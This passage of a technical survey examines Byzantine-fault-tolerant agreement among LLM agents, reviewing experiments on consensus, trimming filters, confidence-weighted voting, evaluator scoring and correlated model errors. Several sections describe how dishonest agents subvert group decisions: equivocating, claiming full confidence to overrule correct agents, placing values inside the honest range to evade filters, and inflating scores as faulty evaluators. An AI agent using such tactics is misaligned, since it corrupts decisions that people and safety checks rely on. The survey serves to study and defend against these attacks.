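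A fixed rule could not have guaranteed that the group chose a number an honest agent started with, though. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and one agent is faulty, no protocol can reliably avoid its number, because it looks like any other. Groups rarely agreed on an invalid number, so this limit doesn't explain the results. The honest agents' instructions may explain some of them. One line required all agents to propose the same value, which a single faulty agent can always prevent, while other lines required only the honest agents to match. An agent that followed the stricter line would have kept voting to continue until time ran out.

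In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) found much higher success rates with stronger models on an easier task. All agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1, and could exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network of 4, 8 or 16 agents. On 27 networks without faulty agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, o4-mini in 92% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 69%. However, the agents had no starting values that limited their choice, so if every copy of a model happens to choose 0, the group succeeds without any discussion.

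The same benchmark includes a harder test in which the agents must elect a leader. A shared preference doesn't help here, because exactly one agent must claim the role and all the others must decline it. Gemini 2.5 Flash again succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in only 19%. Differences this large suggest that many of the failures Berdoz and colleagues saw came from using small models. But AgentsNet has no faulty agents, so it doesn't test whether the stronger models could cope with them.

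### Trimming extreme values in code

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar number task to a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used 15 honest agents and a growing number of faulty ones. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven faulty agents in this setup, because 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. The prompted agents often failed with far fewer. With six faulty agents, they reached agreement in none of 30 trials, ten each with limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

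Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical work on agreement. Before an agent sees the proposals, code sorts them and discards the f lowest and f highest, where f is the number of faulty agents the designer expects.

Suppose the shop has seven copies, of which at most two are faulty. The five honest copies propose credits of 18, 21, 22, 26 and 30 euros, and the faulty ones propose 1 and 49. One round works as follows:

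1. The code sorts the proposals into 1, 18, 21, 22, 26, 30, 49.
2. It discards the two lowest, 1 and 18, and the two highest, 30 and 49.
3. It keeps 21, 22 and 26.
4. In a fully coded protocol, it then applies a fixed rule such as taking the average, which is 23.

Every honest copy has the same list and gets 23, so the copies agree after one round.

The filter discards two honest proposals along with the faulty ones, but every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest proposals. Suppose a faulty copy's value survives. The filter has discarded two values at or below it and two at or above it. Only one other copy is faulty, so at least one discarded value on each side came from an honest copy. The surviving value therefore lies between two honest ones.

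Agreement takes longer if the faulty copies equivocate. Suppose they send 1 and 2 to copy A, but 48 and 49 to copy E. A keeps 18, 21 and 22, which average about 20.3, while E keeps 22, 26 and 30, which average 26. The two copies are now less than six euros apart, whereas the honest proposals originally spanned twelve. Further rounds reduce the gap.

In the experiments, the model still chose its next number after reading the trimmed list, so the proof, which assumes a fixed rule, doesn't cover the results. The filter still raised the success rate to about 100%. It also worked when it was configured for six faulty agents but there were only four, two or none. With none, agreement rose from 60% to 100%. The filter had left each agent only two or three proposals, all from the middle of the list, so part of its benefit seems to come from giving the models less to disagree about, apart from any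 protection against attackers.

These figures come from small samples, with 30 trials for each main setting and 10 for each variation. Even if a method succeeds in all 10 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which Anand and Pappas use in their charts, extends down to a success rate of 72%. For 30 out of 30, it extends down to 89%. Without the filter and with two faulty agents, success rates in sets of ten trials ranged from 0% to 80%, depending partly on the temperature and the number of rounds.

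The attack was also one the filter could easily stop. Anand and Pappas told the faulty agents to push towards the ends of the range, where trimming removes their proposals, and did not tell them about the filter. This is why the filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents. Above that bound, at least one attack can succeed, but others may still fail. As Anand and Pappas point out, an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

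Their definition of success is also looser than that of Berdoz and colleagues, because the honest agents only have to hold the same number at the end. In the example, a group that settled on 23 would succeed even though no honest copy started with 23. A group that always answered 25 would also succeed. Berdoz and colleagues would count the first outcome as invalid, and the second too unless an honest agent had started with 25, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

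### Agents that change their answers

When agents discuss a question instead of choosing an arbitrary number, the majority answer may change. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematics problem. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, but a vote after the first round would have chosen 17.

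Ruan and colleagues conclude that Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols for crash failures, do not suit such discussions. With either protocol, the replicas would still agree, because each would record 17 and keep it, but the protocol would make a provisional opinion permanent.

In the Aegean system, the models produce the answers, and code collects them, counts them and decides when to stop. The code accepts an answer only after it has kept enough support for a set number of rounds. It then cancels any work that slower agents haven't finished, which can save a lot of time. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the slowest of three models took 371 seconds per round on average, and the fastest took about six. Across four benchmarks, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than other methods, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of theirs.

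How often agents change their answers depends on the model. On 100 general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 answers after an exchange, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 63%. Aegean's guarantee that answers never get worse assumes that an agent always matches the best answer it reads, and a model that rarely changes its answers may not do so. The design also assumes that faulty agents only stop responding, so it does not protect against an agent that argues for a wrong answer.

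### Confidence-weighted voting

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of seven agents can reach the right answer when six of them are Byzantine. The one-third bound allows only two faulty agents in seven.

Their method gives more weight to more confident agents. Each agent supplies an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Code then averages the confidence behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters matters only in a tie. Suppose one refund agent replies "refuse" with a confidence of 0.9, and six others reply "approve" with 0.6. If all the agents are connected, the six switch to "refuse" and the group refuses the refund. Even if no agent switched, "refuse" would win because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

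In one version of the method, the models report their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. With all seven agents connected, the group solved nine out of ten arithmetic problems using reported confidence and all ten using the classifier.

These results are consistent with the one-third bound, which describes the worst case. When too many agents are faulty, they can defeat the protocol by behaving in some particular way. Zheng and colleagues did not look for such behaviour. Their "malicious" agents were weaker models that received the same instructions as the honest one and tried to answer correctly. In the test with reported confidence, 70% of all the initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time.

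The task is also different. The bound applies when agents depend on each other for information, as when only copy A knows a return date and the others have to rely on messages about it. In an arithmetic problem, each agent has the whole question, so the honest agent could ignore the other six and still be right. Agreement in the classical sense is also automatic, because it is required only among honest agents and here there is only one.

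The team used only ten questions for each task and chose them so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. In the tests with the classifier, exactly one initial answer in seven was right, which fits an honest agent that was always right and six others that were always wrong. On a larger set of arithmetic answers, the classifier was only about 85% accurate at judging correctness, so its perfect score would probably not hold on more questions. It also needs access to each agent's internal activations and someone to run it honestly, so it is in effect a trusted component.

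Reported confidence did not help on ten safety questions that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. With all agents connected, the group made the right decision on 30% of them. In an earlier test with the same models and questions but no confidence scores, it was right on 80%.

A dishonest agent can exploit the rule that lets one correct agent overrule six mistaken ones. If it claims a confidence of 1.0, honest agents can at best tie with it, so it can overrule six correct agents. Lee and colleagues tested this attack with one dishonest agent in a group of seven. When all the agents were connected, their average accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 61.9% to zero.

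### Letting other agents judge the answers

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores the sender's confidence. Each agent asks its own model to solve the problem and then to give every answer it has received a score between 0 and 1. Code discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below the agent's own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects. The model then reads the remaining answers with their scores and keeps or revises its own answer. The code doesn't discard the highest-scoring answers because the receiver assigned the scores itself, so a high score isn't suspicious in the way a high proposed number can be.

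In this method, each agent makes one model call at the start and two in each round, so seven agents running six rounds make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question. The network also needs enough connections that discarding F messages per agent does not divide the group. If all seven agents are connected to one another, F can be as high as three.

The filter's accuracy depends on the receiver's judgement. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer.

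One experiment used 500 mathematics problems and seven agents, all connected to one another: four copies of Qwen3-4B, two copies of a weaker model and one attacker. The Qwen3-4B agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, and the weaker agents' rose from 42% to 55%. When votes were weighted by confidence and the attacker claimed full confidence, the Qwen3-4B agents' accuracy fell from 68% to 47%.

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, on another set of competition problems, with four honest copies facing three attackers. The honest copies solved every problem before the discussion began. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with confidence-weighted voting. A plain vote before the discussion would have beaten both, because four of the seven answers were correct on every problem. Discussion could not have improved a perfect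 start, so the test measures how much harm the filter prevents. The attackers were fairly easy to recognise, because they sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question without seeing each other's work. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, each worth up to 20 points. Code distributes the answers and scores by reliable broadcast, which rules out equivocation. It then combines the evaluators' scores for each answer using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to those scores. A few extreme scores move this point less than they would move an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

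In one example, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added faulty ones that gave an attacker's answer 100 points and every other answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators but chose the attacker's answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were in the majority.

In this example, an ordinary average of the published scores would have tolerated five faulty evaluators, only one fewer than the geometric median did. The honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the attacker's answer 181. Each faulty evaluator adds 100 points to the attacker's answer and none to the best answer, so the attacker's answer loses with five faulty evaluators, when it has 681 points, and wins with six, when it has 781.

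On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two kinds of protocol in which agents vote on a leader's answer. They got those two figures without running the protocols, by assuming that the leader's answer would always rank about a third of the way or halfway down the list of answers. This leaves out the cases where the leader has the best answer. The evaluators' scores were unreliable even though the evaluators were generally stronger models than the workers. In the example with eight honest evaluators, one wrong answer got a combined score of 83 and one correct answer got 56.

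### Which models the experiments used

The table compares the experiments by their size and by how much they left to the models.

| Study | Models | Agents | Number of tests | What the models decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B | 4 to 16 honest, or 8 honest with 1 to 4 faulty | 600 runs without faulty agents, 25 per setting with them | The next number and when to stop |
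| Grötschla and colleagues | Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 to 16, none faulty | 27 networks | All messages and the final value |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 honest and a varying number of faulty | 30 trials per main setting, 10 per variation | The next number |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3 8B | 1 honest and 6 weaker | 10 questions per task | The answer and, in one version, its confidence |
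| Lee and colleagues | Pairs from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 or 9, with 1 to 3 attackers | From 30 questions to full benchmarks | The answer and the scores for other answers |
| Jo and Park | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 workers, mostly stronger evaluators | Separate groups of workers and evaluators | 100 questions | The answers and their scores |

The two studies of prompted agreement with faulty agents, by Berdoz and colleagues and by Anand and Pappas, used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their failure rates probably overstate how often the strongest models of 2026 would fail at the same task. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether this is true, because code handled the exchange and the filtering.

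Even with a stronger model, there would still be good reason to leave the counting to code. Code can take the median of seven proposals without any model calls, and it gives the same result every time. The model's ability matters for making the proposals and for judging other agents' answers when no program can check them.

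## Does agreement among replicas show that the answer is right?

Agreement among replicas is good evidence for an answer if the replicas rarely make the same mistake, but votes alone cannot guarantee that the answer is right. That requires something more, such as a program that checks the answer or a known limit on how many replicas can be wrong at once.

### A proposal to put AI decisions to a vote

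deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that critical AI decisions should come from several models under Byzantine agreement instead of from a single model. Their system runs the usual 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones. All the modules receive the same input, such as a camera image or a user's question. Each works in isolation, so a faulty module can influence the result only through its vote.

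A consensus layer then selects one output. This layer can be a separate voter, or the modules can run a protocol such as PBFT among themselves. The system may first convert the outputs into a small set of actions or labels so that they can be compared. A supervisor can restart or replace any module that the others outvote too often.

If one of five modules is faulty, deVadoss and Artzt would let the system act after three or four approvals. When the modules agree among themselves, only four approvals are safe, because two groups of three could have only the faulty module in common.

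They conclude that the modules will agree on a correct outcome as long as most of them are correct. However, the protocol can only make the working modules settle on the same output, and doesn't affect how many modules judge a case correctly.

deVadoss and Artzt recognise this limit. To keep the modules from making the same mistakes, they recommend different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran the same software, so one design error could have affected all four. A fifth computer ran independently written software as a backup. They also concede that modules with a shared bias or a flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision, so voting should complement careful training and testing, not replace them. The paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence on how often diverse modules would be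 wrong together.

### When the outvoted module is right

In one example, five modules of a self-driving car classify an object on the road. Four label it a plastic bag and vote to continue, so the car continues, even though the fifth labels it a person and votes to brake.

deVadoss and Artzt stipulate that the fifth module is mistaken, which makes the outcome a success. But the car's controller has only the votes, and it would have the same votes if the object were a person whom four modules had failed to recognise. A stricter protocol would not help, because four out of five is already the full Byzantine quorum for n = 5 and f = 1.

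Even when the majority is very probably right, following it can be the wrong decision, because hitting a person is much worse than stopping for a bag. Suppose that four modules share a camera, the fifth uses radar, and one in 1,000 objects of this kind is a person. The camera modules always recognise a bag, but when the object is a person, all four miss it in 5% of cases. The radar module detects 90% of people, whether or not the camera modules miss them, and mistakes 1% of bags for people.

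Of 200,000 objects, 200 are people and the rest are bags. The camera modules miss ten of the people, and the radar module detects nine of those ten. The radar module also raises a false alarm for 1,998 of the 199,800 bags. The car therefore gets this four-to-one vote 2,007 times, and the majority is right in 99.6% of those cases. If the car brakes every time, it makes 1,998 unnecessary stops and avoids hitting nine people. Braking is the better policy if hitting a person is more than 222 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

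The result depends heavily on the shared camera. If each of the four modules independently missed 5% of people, a person would be present in only about one in 1.8 million four-to-one votes to continue, and continuing would be much easier to defend.

deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off in general terms. If three of five modules must agree before the car treats something as a hazard, there are fewer false alarms, but the car may miss a hazard that only one specialised module can detect. If one alarm is enough, a single faulty module can stop the car. They describe Byzantine protocols as cautious because the system doesn't act without a quorum. This is true of refunds, since the shop can hold the money while a person looks at the case. A moving car has no such neutral option, because if it doesn't brake, it drives on. The designer has to choose which action needs the votes. If continuing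 required all five, the car in the example would brake.

The supervisor could make the problem worse. The radar module disagrees with the others both when it detects a person they missed and when it raises a false alarm. A supervisor that replaces modules that often disagree with the rest might remove the only one able to detect those people.

The same difficulty affects chat assistants, another of their examples. If one of three answers contains forbidden content that the other two avoid, the system discards that answer. But if two copies comply with a harmful request and the third refuses, the refusal deviates from the majority.

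### What a count of votes cannot show

He and Yu, who introduced the class of epistemic faults for honest but wrong judgements, prove that every rule based only on votes has this problem. Their proof compares two situations that produce the same votes.

Suppose the shop has seven copies of its refund agent, and its payment rule depends only on which copies voted, how they voted and whether their signatures are genuine. On Monday, all seven approve a valid request. On Tuesday, all seven approve an invalid one because they misread the same clause of the policy. The rule receives seven signed approvals on both days, so if it pays on Monday, it must also pay on Tuesday. The same argument applies to any other pattern of votes that the rule accepts. Therefore, the only rule of this kind guaranteed never to approve an invalid request is one that never approves anything.

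The proof allows the copies' errors to follow any pattern, including one in which all seven misread every request of a certain kind. To rule out that pattern, a designer needs information beyond the votes. According to He and Yu, this information could come from a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a limit on how many copies wrongly approve the same request.

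The theorem rules out a guarantee, but votes can still be useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers answer questions independently and found that agreement tracked correctness. The models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 14.3% of a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Agreement after discussion can be less informative. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims.

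### Why more copies of one model may not help

Suppose one copy of the refund agent wrongly approves 2% of invalid requests. If copies erred independently, a majority vote among three copies would wrongly approve about 0.12% of invalid requests, and a vote among more copies would wrongly approve even fewer.

Now suppose half of the wrong approvals come from a clause the model always misreads. Every copy then approves the 1% of invalid requests that depend on this clause. Even if the shop ran thirty copies and required a unanimous vote, at least 1% of invalid requests would still get through.

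He and Yu prove this in general. If a common cause makes every copy of a model approve the same invalid request, and there are enough copies to meet the threshold, the system's error rate is at least the probability of that cause. Adding more copies of the same model can't lower this minimum.

This minimum applies only if the copies can meet the threshold without votes from other models. Suppose the shop requires five votes and expects at most one malicious copy. It can run up to three copies of any one model, because if all three make the same error, they and the malicious copy cast only four approvals. The precaution fails if the other models misread the same clause.

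### How many votes to require

Designers usually set a limit f on the number of Byzantine replicas. He and Yu add two more limits, which they call budgets, for replicas that follow the protocol:

- The budget e limits how many of these replicas wrongly approve the same invalid request.
- The budget u limits how many of them fail to give usable support to a valid request. They may reject it, abstain, answer too late, or answer in a form that the voter can't match with the other votes.

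Each budget has a small probability of being exceeded. If that probability is 5%, for example, e is the smallest number such that the count of wrong approvals is higher than e at most 5% of the time.

He and Yu point out that the error rates of single copies and pairs of copies are not enough to determine e. Suppose three copies each wrongly approve half of a difficult class of invalid requests, and any two of them both approve a quarter of those requests. With these rates, all three might never be wrong together, and e would be at most 2. But all three might also be wrong together on a quarter of the requests, and e would then be 3 for any permitted probability below a quarter.

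Now let n copies vote on a submitted request, with q approvals required. Three conditions limit the choice of q.

**Validity holds if q > f + e.** An invalid request can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine copies and e from mistaken ones, so it cannot reach the q approvals needed to pass.

Agreement requires 2q − n > f, the usual overlap condition for Byzantine quorums, which keeps two conflicting decisions from both passing. Mistaken copies don't count toward f, because they don't send conflicting votes.

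Liveness requires q ≤ n − f − u. Up to u of the copies that follow the protocol may give no usable support, so a valid request is guaranteed only n − f − u approvals instead of the usual n − f.

The table applies these conditions to seven copies with f = 1 and u = 1.

| Condition | Required q if e = 2 | Required q if e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | At least 4 | At least 6 |
| Agreement | At least 5 | At least 5 |
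| Liveness | At most 5 | At most 5 |
| All three | Exactly 5 | No value works |

If e = 4, an invalid request can collect five approvals, and a valid one is guaranteed at most five. Any threshold low enough to pass every valid request therefore also lets some invalid ones through. He and Yu's illustrative figures for seven copies of one model are even less favourable, with e = 5 and u = 2. The shop would then need to require all seven approvals to keep out invalid requests, but a valid request would be guaranteed only four.

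An eighth copy solves the problem if e stays at 4, because q = 6 then meets all three conditions. With whole-number budgets, a suitable threshold exists whenever n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. But if the eighth copy runs the same model and makes the same mistakes, e rises to 5 and the shop needs a ninth. Each further copy that makes those mistakes also raises the number required by one, so the shop never has enough.

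When errors are less closely linked, the budgets can reduce the number of copies needed. The shop that expected one malicious copy and two honestly mistaken ones needed ten copies if it counted all three as Byzantine. If the two mistaken copies can err in either direction, e and u are both 2, and eight copies with q = 5 are enough. Fewer are needed because the agreement condition has to allow for only one copy that sends conflicting votes.

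The same conditions apply to the car if "continue" is the action that needs approval. Four modules that share a camera can wrongly approve it together, so e = 4. Even with no malicious module, the car needs all five votes to continue, so a single false alarm will stop it. If one module may also be malicious, no threshold is safe with five modules.

### How much the conditions establish

He and Yu's theorems follow quickly from their definitions. If at most f + e copies approve an invalid request, it cannot reach a threshold above f + e. The conditions are still useful because they identify the numbers a designer has to find.

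Those numbers may be hard to find. The budgets apply only to a particular set of copies doing a particular kind of work, and they can change with a new model version, prompt, data source or type of customer. He and Yu suggest that an estimate should normally expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model or its tools change. They also warn that a few hundred test cases can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

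Their definition of e for a whole workload is strict, because the limit must hold for every invalid request in the workload. A single request that reliably misleads six of the seven copies would raise e to at least 6. In their worked example, however, they choose e so that up to 5% of invalid requests may exceed it. This guarantee is much weaker, since 50 out of 1,000 invalid requests could exceed the limit.

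In this July 2026 preprint, He and Yu invented the figures in the worked example to illustrate the method, and they have not measured the budgets for any real group of agents. Whether e can be small in practice depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

The agreement and liveness conditions also have a close precedent in *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022), which describes protocols that handle a mixture of faults under partial synchrony. *Basilic* distinguishes t Byzantine replicas, d "deceitful" replicas, which send conflicting messages, and b "benign" replicas, which are faulty but never send conflicting messages. It proves that n replicas can reach consensus only if n > 3t + d + 2b, and its protocols achieve this bound.

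Seven replicas can therefore tolerate one fault of each kind, because seven is greater than 3 + 1 + 2. The threshold must be greater than (n + t + d)/2 for agreement and at most n − t − b for liveness, so here it must be five. Each deceitful replica adds only one to the bound because its conflicting signed messages prove that it is faulty, which lets the others exclude it.

Without deceitful replicas, these two thresholds are the same as He and Yu's agreement and liveness conditions, with t in place of f and b in place of u. He and Yu add a validity condition, q > f + e. Basilic doesn't need it because Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that each correct replica can check validity for itself.

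That assumption matters because an honest agent can wrongly approve an invalid request. The agent sends no conflicting messages, so it is at worst benign by Basilic's definition, but enough such approvals can still get the request accepted. He and Yu confuse this point in their own comparison by describing deceitful replicas as unable to equivocate, although Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli define them by their conflicting messages.

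### When a program can check the decision

Classical protocols can exclude invalid decisions because the agreement problem they solve includes a validity property, which specifies the acceptable decisions. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues explain in *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) that agreement and liveness alone don't define a useful protocol, because replicas could satisfy both by always deciding on the same preset value.

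Many validity properties refer only to what the replicas propose. Under strong validity, for example, if all correct replicas propose the same value, they cannot decide on a different one, so the property doesn't protect against a shared mistake. If every copy that follows the protocol proposes "approve" for the return on day 45, the group cannot refuse it.

External validity instead requires every decision to pass a test set by the application. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced the property. As *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines it, every replica must know the test and be able to compute it efficiently. A proposal may come from a faulty replica, and it may include evidence that it passes the test.

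For the 30-day rule, a proposal could contain a delivery date signed by the carrier and a return date signed by the warehouse. Ordinary code on each copy would verify both signatures, count the days between the dates, and reject any proposal with more than 30. No copy that runs this code correctly would vote for the return on day 45, whatever answer its model produced. In He and Yu's terms, e would be zero for this rule. The shop would still have to trust the carrier and the warehouse to sign true dates.

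The test doesn't reduce the communication needed to reach agreement. Civit and colleagues prove that, for every non-trivial validity property in their model, the number of messages grows at least with the square of the number of faulty replicas a protocol tolerates. Their model excludes external validity, but *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) extends the result to it for any protocol that can reach different decisions in different fault-free runs.

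External validity also requires all correct copies to get the same result from the test. If the test is a language model's opinion on whether a scratch justifies a discount, A may accept a proposal that B rejects, and both may be wrong. He and Yu designed their budgets for such judgements.

Many decisions combine the two. When a customer reports a broken lamp, code can check the dates, the price and whether the shop has already refunded the order. The models have to judge from a photograph whether the damage happened in transit. The code rejects any request that fails its checks, even if every model approves it, so e only has to cover the models' mistakes about the photograph.

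## How often do AI replicas make the same mistake?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would explain. Across two large sets of models, they did so 42% and 60% of the time, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A majority vote can still remove many errors, but fewer than it would if the models' errors were independent. Engineers found the same thing in the 1980s with programs written by separate teams, and their explanation also fits AI models.

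### Programs by separate teams

In N-version programming, a method from 1978, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This is meant to protect against design faults, which identical copies would share, but it works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted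 28th program.

The average program failed on 0.07% of the tests, and six programs never failed. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, and even the most experienced real-time programmer's version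 shared several faults with others.

Groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right on every test, since at most eight failed together, but few projects could have paid for 27 versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have now made extra versions cheap enough for people to try the method again.

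### Why some inputs mislead everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely separately. They imagine all the programs that people might write for one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two separate teams then correspond to two random draws from this population. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

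P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

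Suppose each of the shop's refund copies answers 10% of requests wrongly. If the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that 5% of requests are misleading, and that each copy gets those wrong 90% of the time and the others wrong 5.8% of the time. Each copy's average error rate is still 10%, because 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.058 ≈ 0.1. But a majority of three is wrong on 97.2% of the misleading requests and about 1% of the others, or 5.8% overall.

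| Copies voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 5% of requests are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Adding copies cannot bring the second rate much below 5%, because 5% of requests mislead most copies. Voting does harm on those requests, since a single copy gets one in ten of them right, while a majority of seven gets only about one in 370. The shop could not discover the problem by testing copies one at a time, because each copy has the same error rate in both cases.

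Eckhardt and Lee worked through similar examples with invented distributions of difficulty. In one, the average program failed on one input in 5,000, and the target for the whole system was less than one failure in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but under the model seventeen were needed. In another, the system was most reliable with seven versions, and adding more made it slightly less reliable.

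A common way to summarise shared errors is an effective number of votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents being right. In the refund example ρ is about 0.37, so three copies count as 1.7 independent votes, and adding more copies can never raise the total above 2.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same relationship to show that adding agents does not make a majority steadily more reliable if the correlation persists.

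Even this measure can be too optimistic. A majority vote of three independent copies would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but in the example no number of copies gets much below 5%. The formula describes how much the vote count varies, which is not enough to determine how often the wrong side gets a majority. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe shared failures, because the chance of failing together differs from input to input.

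### The case for independent versions

Advocates of N-version programming rejected Knight and Leveson's result. One was Algirdas Avižienis, whose later taxonomy supplied the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avižienis argued that the students had followed a casual process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He pointed to a six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs. Only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team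 had tested for independence.

Their best evidence was a replication in which NASA had twenty programs written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed nearly a million simulated uses and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Single programs failed 0.6% of the time on average and groups of three failed 0.02% of the time, so this experiment also supports voting, though not the calculation that assumes independent failures.

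Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a group as failed when most of its versions failed, even if the outputs differed, but a voter accepts a wrong result only if enough wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. The better definition depends on the use. If three refund copies propose three different wrong amounts, the shop delays the customer but does not pay the wrong sum, so it would want to count delays and wrong payments separately. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", all wrong answers match, so the distinction disappears.

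### Shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong.

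| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The rates expected by chance differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

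In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues found that the models' deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Fit is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these shared deviations may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. How often two replicas would give a voter the same wrong answer also depends on how often they err on the same question. If both are wrong on the same 15% of questions and their answers match in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer to 9% of all questions.

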